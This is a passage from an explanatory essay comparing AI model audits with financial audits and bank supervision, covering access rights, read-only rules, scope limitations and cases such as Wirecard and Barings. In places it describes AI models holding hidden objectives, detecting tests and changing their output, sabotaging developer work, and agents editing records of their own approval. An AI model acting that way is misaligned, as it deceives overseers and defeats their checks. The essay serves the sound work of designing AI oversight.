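- The developer can't remove a finding, a refused request or the auditor's statement about the effect of redactions.

Some evidence is both secret and essential. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator is the better check, because the board answers for the company's success. Where no regulator is available, the company and the auditor can name a neutral reviewer in their contract. The reviewer reads each disputed passage under a confidentiality agreement and decides within a few days whether the auditor may publish it, must paraphrase it or must leave it out.

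## How access differs in financial audits and bank supervision

Proposals for AI audits often borrow from finance, where outsiders have long examined companies' records. A company's external auditor gives an opinion on its published accounts. A bank examiner works for the government and checks whether a bank is sound and obeys the law. Companies also use separation of duties among their own staff, so that no one person both makes a transaction and records it. AI auditors do some of the work of external auditors and bank examiners but have much weaker powers.

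### The external auditor

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish audited accounts every year. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act makes a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It also bars officers and directors from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms.

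British and German law give auditors an express right to see a company's books. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't, so a US auditor's leverage comes mainly from the audit opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, auditors can give an unqualified, or clean, opinion only if they were able to carry out every procedure they considered necessary. A company that withholds records therefore risks losing the clean opinion it needs to stay listed.

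Auditors must get some evidence from outside the company. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which covers fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires them to check cash held at a bank either by asking the bank or by looking directly at the bank's records. Some banks give auditors "read-only" access to balances or transactions for this purpose, according to Thomson Reuters. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes the standards for audits of most private US companies, has adopted a similar rule requiring outside confirmation of cash unless certain conditions exist, according to WICPA's *New AICPA standard enhances audit procedures* (2026).

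### The bank examiner

Bank examiners don't need a bank's consent to examine it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States under a law from the 1860s, now 12 U.S.C. § 481. Its examiners can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and can question the bank's officers and agents under oath. A separate section, 12 U.S.C. § 1820, gives examiners similar power over banks with federal deposit insurance and provides for subpoenas and annual on-site examinations.

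The OCC has also long kept resident examiners at the largest banks. They get to know the staff and systems and can follow a problem as it develops, but they can still miss problems. About 65 OCC examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A US Senate investigation found that the bank withheld some information from the examiners, and that the examiners missed warnings in the reports they did receive.

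The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the most important banks in the euro area. Under its *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), inspectors can demand and copy any document within the inspection's scope and require explanations from employees of any seniority. They also get read-only access to all relevant IT systems, databases and files. The guide forbids them to request or accept access rights that would let them modify the bank's documents or data. This also protects the inspectors, since the bank can't blame them for a record that changed during the visit.

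ECB inspectors with read-only access can still learn how a bank's models behave under unusual conditions. They ask the bank to run the models on past or hypothetical market conditions, then examine the results. An AI auditor could similarly ask a developer to run experiments that involve fine-tuning a model or altering its activations, but the auditor would need some way to check that the developer had run them as asked.

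Banks get at least five working days' notice of most inspections, but the ECB can arrive unannounced if the inspection requires it. *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026) puts the typical on-site phase at 4 to 16 weeks. METR's three-week tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI were shorter than that, and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were near the low end of the range. The ECB takes an average of 29 weeks from the first meeting to the final report, down from 33 in 2025, and an AI developer might replace the audited model in that time.

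### Separation of duties

In a well-run company, the person who approves a payment doesn't also send the money, record it in the ledger or compare the ledger with the bank statement, so a thief would need an accomplice. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. Leeson also controlled the office that settled and recorded his trades, so he could hide the losses in an account that his managers didn't examine.

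Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year, and it requires auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on those controls. The external auditor tests whether the company really separates duties but doesn't take on any of those duties.

An AI developer can separate duties within the company. The engineers who train a model shouldn't approve its release, and the team that runs a monitor shouldn't be able to delete the logs needed to find what it missed. AI agents need similar limits, because an agent that can write code, approve it and edit the record of its approval has roughly Leeson's position. These controls are useful but don't replace an outside audit, since the same chief executive can overrule all of these teams. The internal checking team in the White House accord is also an internal control. The accord's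 external auditor would have a different job, which should include testing whether that team can say no.

### When the company refuses

An external auditor who can't get enough evidence has two main options. A qualified opinion approves the accounts except for a named matter. A disclaimer states that the auditor expresses no opinion at all. The choice depends on how important the missing evidence is and how much of the accounts it could affect. If the client itself imposed a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. (An adverse opinion is different, because there the auditor has the evidence and concludes that the accounts are wrong.)

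The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a disclaimer of opinion in place of an audit report, so a company that receives one may lose its listing or its access to investors. That risk gives the company a reason to open its records, so the auditor doesn't have to force access to them.

Bank examiners can legally compel access. Under § 481, a bank that refuses information about an affiliate, such as another company in its group, can lose its rights and franchises, and the Comptroller can fine it up to $5,000 for each day of the refusal. These penalties cover only information about affiliates, but examiners have other powers over the bank itself. Corruptly obstructing an examination is also a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. If someone opposes an ECB inspection, the national authority must help the inspectors, although some countries require a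 court's permission first.

Charnock and colleagues cite § 481 as an example of on-site evaluation in another industry. The comparison supports putting AI auditors in developers' offices, but it can mislead readers about the auditors' authority. An AI auditor working on site still usually depends on a contract, and only the European Commission can currently compel a developer to open a model's internals.

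| | External financial auditor | Bank examiner | Separation of duties | AI auditor in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | An audit firm that the board's audit committee hires | The government | The company | Usually a nonprofit or private firm, sometimes a government |
| Source of access | Contract and the need for a clean opinion; an express legal right in some countries | Law | The company's own rules | Mostly contract or a voluntary promise |
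| What they can see | Whatever the auditor considers necessary for an opinion on the accounts | All the bank's affairs in the US; everything within the inspection's scope at the ECB | Only what each job requires | What the developer agrees to show |
| If the company refuses | Qualified opinion or disclaimer | Legal compulsion and penalties | Managers or the board decide | The auditor can report the refusal, if the contract allows it |
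| Main reader | Investors | The supervisor | Managers and the board | The developer, and the public after any redactions |

The last row matters for how much AI auditors can learn from finance about publication. US bank examination reports are normally confidential, so banks can show examiners damaging evidence without revealing it to depositors or competitors. But under Section 481, if a bank doesn't follow the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller can publish the report after giving 90 days' notice. An AI audit contract could include a similar rule, with shorter deadlines, for weaknesses that a developer doesn't fix.

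### How a model differs from a set of accounts

Ledger entries have agreed meanings. If a shop sells a coat for $100 in cash, its accountant adds $100 to cash and $100 to revenue, and any other accountant can tell what happened. The two amounts must match, so an auditor can also catch some mistakes by arithmetic alone.

A model's activations have no such shared list of accounts. Suppose a layer produces a list of numbers $h$, and the next step multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$. A developer could rotate the list with a matrix $Q$ and adjust the weights to compensate:

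$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh$$

Nearly every number in the list could change while the result stayed the same. In many modern language models, a developer can make such a change throughout the network, after some adjustments to the weights, without changing the model's answers. The 500th number in a layer therefore has no fixed meaning that an auditor could look up, so the auditor has to train and check a probe for each model.

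The contrast is weaker for the parts of accounting that depend on forecasts and judgement. Two competent accountants may disagree by millions about a bank's future losses on loans. But they at least agree on what the estimate is supposed to measure, and the bank will eventually learn how many borrowers default.

An auditor can also confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, which keeps its own record and has good reason to keep it accurate because it owes the company that money. No outsider keeps an independent record of a model's goals. The developer may not know them either, so even an honest answer from its staff wouldn't establish what they are.

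Third parties can help check some other claims about AI. If a developer says it had no undisclosed training runs, its cloud provider can confirm how much computing time it bought. This check works less well for Google, which owns most of the data centres it uses. A company that an AI agent attacked can compare its own server logs with the developer's transcripts.

Copying poses a different risk in AI audits than in bank supervision. An ECB inspector may take away copies of a bank's documents, and someone who stole them could embarrass the bank, trade on its secrets or approach its customers, but wouldn't own its deposits or branches. A stolen copy of a model's weights, however, is a working copy of the product. In finance, a read-only rule mainly protects records against tampering. AI audits need that rule for the same reason, but they also need limits on what can be taken off-site.

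The people who prepare a company's accounts can react to an audit. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers used a type of short-term loan it called Repo 105 to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet around the end of a quarter, which made the bank look safer in its published figures than it usually was. Bank supervisors can reduce this problem by visiting on unexpected dates. Surprise helps less with an AI model because, unlike a set of accounts, the model itself may detect a test from the prompt and change its output, however little warning its developer had.

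The last difference is that finance has settled standards. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a clean opinion means the accounts are fair "in all material respects" under a named reporting framework. An error is material if it could matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors often start with a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, or $10 million for a company that earned $200 million. Under *AS 3105*, they must also consider what kind of item is wrong and how far the error spreads through the accounts.

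A percentage would be a poor starting point for an AI audit because harms from AI don't add up like small errors in an expense account. If an agent behaves properly in 99.999% of a million runs, it still misbehaves in ten, and one of those could be a break-in at another company. An auditor has to decide in advance which single events would matter, then work out whether the evidence could reveal them.

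Standards are also why investors accept an audit opinion without seeing most of the evidence. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers, but the PCAOB can inspect them and discipline the firm. METR's November report on Anthropic also left out much of its best evidence, but its readers had no inspector to rely on, so they had less reason to trust its conclusions than investors have to trust an audit opinion.

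### Confirming a bank balance and testing for a hidden objective

Suppose a company reports that it had $50 million in a bank account on 31 December. The auditor finds the bank's address independently and sends a request directly to the bank. The request can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. AS 2310 notes that this may give more reliable evidence than asking the bank to agree with a figure. The bank must reply directly to the auditor. If the reply goes to the company first, the auditor asks the bank to send it again, directly to the auditor.

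In 2003 the auditors of an offshore subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian food company, held a letter on Bank of America letterhead confirming an account with nearly €4 billion, but the letter was forged and the account didn't exist. AS 2310 also bars auditors from using an electronic go-between to carry confirmations if the audited company can override the go-between's security controls.

If the bank replies that the account held $50 million, the auditor has strong evidence for that part of the financial statements. If the bank reports $5 million instead, the company has a specific discrepancy to explain.

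Suppose a developer claims that Model A has no hidden objective. The auditor first has to define "hidden objective". "A goal that the developer didn't intend and that the model tries to conceal" is clearer, but people could still argue about whether a habit of flattering users counts as a goal. The auditor then tries varied prompts, including prefilled replies, and searches a sample of the training data. If the developer permits it, the auditor may also train probes or fine-tune a copy of the model.

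If prompting uncovers a plan by the model to mislead its developer, the auditor can investigate it. If not, the model may have no hidden objective, or the auditor may have used the wrong prompts.

A little arithmetic shows how differently the two clean results should affect a reader. Let $p$ be the chance of a problem before the audit and $d$ the chance that the audit would detect it. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a problem remains after a clean result is

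$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% in both cases. A bank confirmation that catches 99% of false balances reduces the chance to about 0.1%. A search that catches half of all hidden objectives, roughly what the best tools achieved on the deliberately altered models in AuditBench, reduces it only to about 5.3%. If real hidden objectives were harder to find and the search caught only 10% of them, the chance would still be 9.1%. The auditor of a real model can't do this calculation because they don't know $d$.

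| Step | $50 million in the bank | No hidden objective in Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Define the claim | An amount, an account and a date | A disputed definition of "objective" |
| Find an outside record | The bank's | None |
| Gather the evidence | One request and one reply | Many prompts, data searches and possibly experiments on a copy |
| Guard against deception | Control the request and reply | Hide the tests, and check that the auditor has the real model |
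| Interpret a clean result | The money was there on that date | These methods didn't find a hidden objective |
| Report a refusal | Qualify the opinion or disclaim it | Name the missing access and withhold any conclusion that depends on it |

The comparison is slightly unfair to AI auditors, because the bank balance is a claim that something exists, while the claim about Model A is that something doesn't. A fairer financial example would be a claim that the company has no secret debts, which auditors also find harder to check. Under AS 2310, auditors should consider asking banks about loans and guarantees as well as cash. If they suspect undisclosed side agreements, they should also consider confirming whether any exist.

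A secret debt usually has a lender who expects repayment, keeps its own record of the loan and may eventually sue, whereas nobody outside an AI company has a corresponding record of a model's hidden objective.

### Bank models as a closer parallel

Some banks calculate how much capital they need using their own models of how likely borrowers are to default. They have a financial reason to prefer optimistic models, because lower estimated risk usually means they need less capital. In an internal model investigation, ECB inspectors examine the methods, data and controls behind such a model as well as its results.

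Inspecting a bank's model resembles an AI audit much more closely than counting cash does, because the model's parameters may mean little on their own, the bank knows more than the inspectors, and the test results need judgement. Inspectors compare what staff do with what the documents require, and at least two inspectors attend significant interviews. Any member of the team can meet an employee without the bank's contact person present if the head of the team thinks it necessary. OpenAI's current assessors would benefit from the same rule about meeting employees.

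The ECB can refuse to let a bank use a new model until the bank fixes a problem, forbid the model's use for certain loans, or set a deadline for repairs. If the bank doesn't comply, the ECB can withdraw its permission to use the model. An equivalent rule for AI might bar a model from running unsupervised agents until its developer repaired a monitor.

One part of the parallel fails, however. A bank can test predictions of default against what borrowers later do. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 1% chance of defaulting, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. With independent defaults, the standard deviation is

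$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$$

so 150 defaults would be strong evidence that the model was too optimistic. Real defaults tend to come together in recessions, which makes the test less precise, but the bank still gets an answer. An AI auditor can check a forecast of how often a monitor will catch planted misbehaviour in much the same way. There is no later count of hidden objectives to compare with a model's clean result.

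American rules on bank models are also weaker than AI researchers may assume. For 15 years the main document was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which asked banks to have independent, well-informed people challenge their models. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the rescinded documents. The Federal Reserve calls the replacement SR 26-2, according to American Banker.

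The new guidance still covers testing, independent checks on a model's concepts and comparisons with real outcomes. But under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks won't face supervisory criticism just for not following it. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, although the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of them. Examiners can still review these systems, because § 481 covers all of a bank's affairs.

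The ECB has also changed its approach. Banks used to need its approval before making any material change to these models, and Zawya reports that some had to run old and new versions side by side for long periods. Since 1 October, banks have been able to adopt material changes to credit-risk models shortly after submitting a complete application. A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) says the bank's internal control function must first confirm that the new model meets the rules.

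AI developers could cite this as a reason not to wait for an auditor before each release, and they would have a fair point about speed, since even a powerful supervisor found prior approval slow. But the ECB can rely more on a bank's internal checks because it has supervised the bank for years and can restrict the model afterwards. A voluntary AI auditor cannot restrict an AI model if its release turns out badly.

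The ECB guide isn't legally binding, and the inspectors' powers come from EU law. The ECB (2026) expects to publish a revised guide by the end of the year to clarify some of its processes, so any clause borrowed from the current guide may need to be checked against the new text.

### Wirecard and access that nobody used

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. The money was supposed to be in accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard in Asia. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

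As Wirecard's auditor, EY had the right under German law to inspect the company's books and assets and demand whatever explanations and evidence it needed. But the Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself, and didn't check directly with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have as much as €1 billion. When EY later contacted two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money, they said the documents were false, and EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts.

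EY blamed an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it. Deception did play a part, but direct confirmation is meant to expose forged documents. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

Supervision failed differently, because Germany's financial regulator treated the parent as a technology company and supervised only its banking subsidiary. The affiliate rule in § 481 addresses this kind of gap, since trouble in one part of a group can cause the rest to fail. An AI audit that covers only a developer's public product has the same weakness.

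The Wirecard case is good evidence against judging an audit by the access its contract grants. An AI auditor might have permission to read every activation and transcript but examine only examples the developer picked. Audit reports should therefore list the main access rights and how the auditor used each one. For example, a statement that the auditor could interview any employee but interviewed none would be more informative than a paragraph about full cooperation.

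### What AI audits can borrow

Read-only accounts would also work well in AI audits. AI contracts should copy the ECB's rule that inspectors may not accept the power to change a bank's records, and apply it to original transcripts, logs and models in use. The contracts should not ban all changes, because auditors need to change an isolated copy of a model when they investigate whether it may be hiding its abilities.

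The ECB's procedure for comments is worth copying too. A bank has two weeks to comment on a draft report, using a table with columns for the disputed passage, the bank's comment and the response of the inspector in charge. The completed table goes into the final report. An AI developer could correct mistakes this way without editing the auditor's text, and if the auditor published the table, readers could judge the disagreements for themselves.

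Cooling-off periods also carry over to AI audits, with changes. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or senior accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. So few organisations can audit frontier models that excluding a whole firm over one person's move could leave a developer with hardly anyone to hire. An AI rule should usually exclude the person instead.

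A senior US bank examiner who had continuing responsibility for a bank generally can't take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator. Congress added the rule in 2004, after the examiner who oversaw Riggs Bank went to work for it. Riggs had hidden accounts for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A one-year wait seems a reasonable minimum for an embedded AI auditor, who may see more valuable secrets than a bank examiner does.

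Long assignments create a related problem even if nobody changes jobs. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead audit partner to step aside after five years, and the ECB doesn't let a bank's day-to-day supervisors lead an on-site inspection, though they can join the team. An AI auditor that keeps people at a developer permanently could likewise bring in someone else to lead each major investigation, and the people based there could still explain how the systems work.

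The most useful loan from finance is the rule on scope limitations, because AI auditors can adopt much of it without a new law. AS 3105 separates three situations that AI reports often run together:

- In a limited engagement, the auditor agrees to examine only one thing, such as the balance sheet, and gets everything needed to do so. METR's assessment of a single OpenAI training run could be an example. A narrow conclusion is fine.
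- In a scope limitation, the auditor can't get evidence that the agreed question requires. If Apollo Research's account of its dispute with OpenAI is right, its broad claims about all of OpenAI's models would be an example. The auditor should qualify those conclusions or give none.
- An uncertainty concerns something that nobody can settle yet, such as the result of a lawsuit. In AI, the closest match is a question that current methods can't answer even with full access. The auditor should explain the uncertainty and not blame the developer for it.

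Limits on an auditor's access are easy to confuse with limits on what anyone knows, and this confusion can help a developer. The developer may say that nobody really understands what goes on inside a model, when the auditor's actual problem is that the developer withheld the training data. Under AS 3105, missing evidence counts as a scope limitation if it exists, or once existed, but management restricted access to it or didn't keep it. AI auditors should apply the same rule to deleted checkpoints and transcripts.

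Wording matters as well. Financial auditors can't just mention a restriction and leave readers to guess what it means. A qualified opinion has to concern the possible effects on the accounts, with the reasons in a separate paragraph. An AI auditor could write:

> We found no evidence that Model A sabotaged its developer's work, but the developer did not let us examine transcripts of the model's internal use, which might have contained such evidence. We therefore give no opinion on whether Model A is safe to use inside the company.

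An auditor that adopts this rule alone may lose work to a competitor that writes more lenient reports. The PCAOB avoids this problem because its standards bind every firm that audits a listed US company. The AI Evaluator Forum could add the rule to AEF-1, which already requires evaluators to disclose when they had too little access. A shared rule without a regulator would be weaker than the PCAOB's, but a developer would have more trouble finding a respected auditor willing to ignore it.

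Other parts of financial auditing don't transfer to AI yet. An AI auditor can't give one clean opinion on a whole model, because no accepted framework defines what a safe model is. The percentage thresholds used in financial audits don't suit rare disasters. Financial auditors normally take copies of documents away with them, but it would be reckless to let AI auditors do the same with model weights. No contract can give a private auditor the powers of a bank examiner, so a developer determined to hide something can still refuse access and accept the bad publicity.
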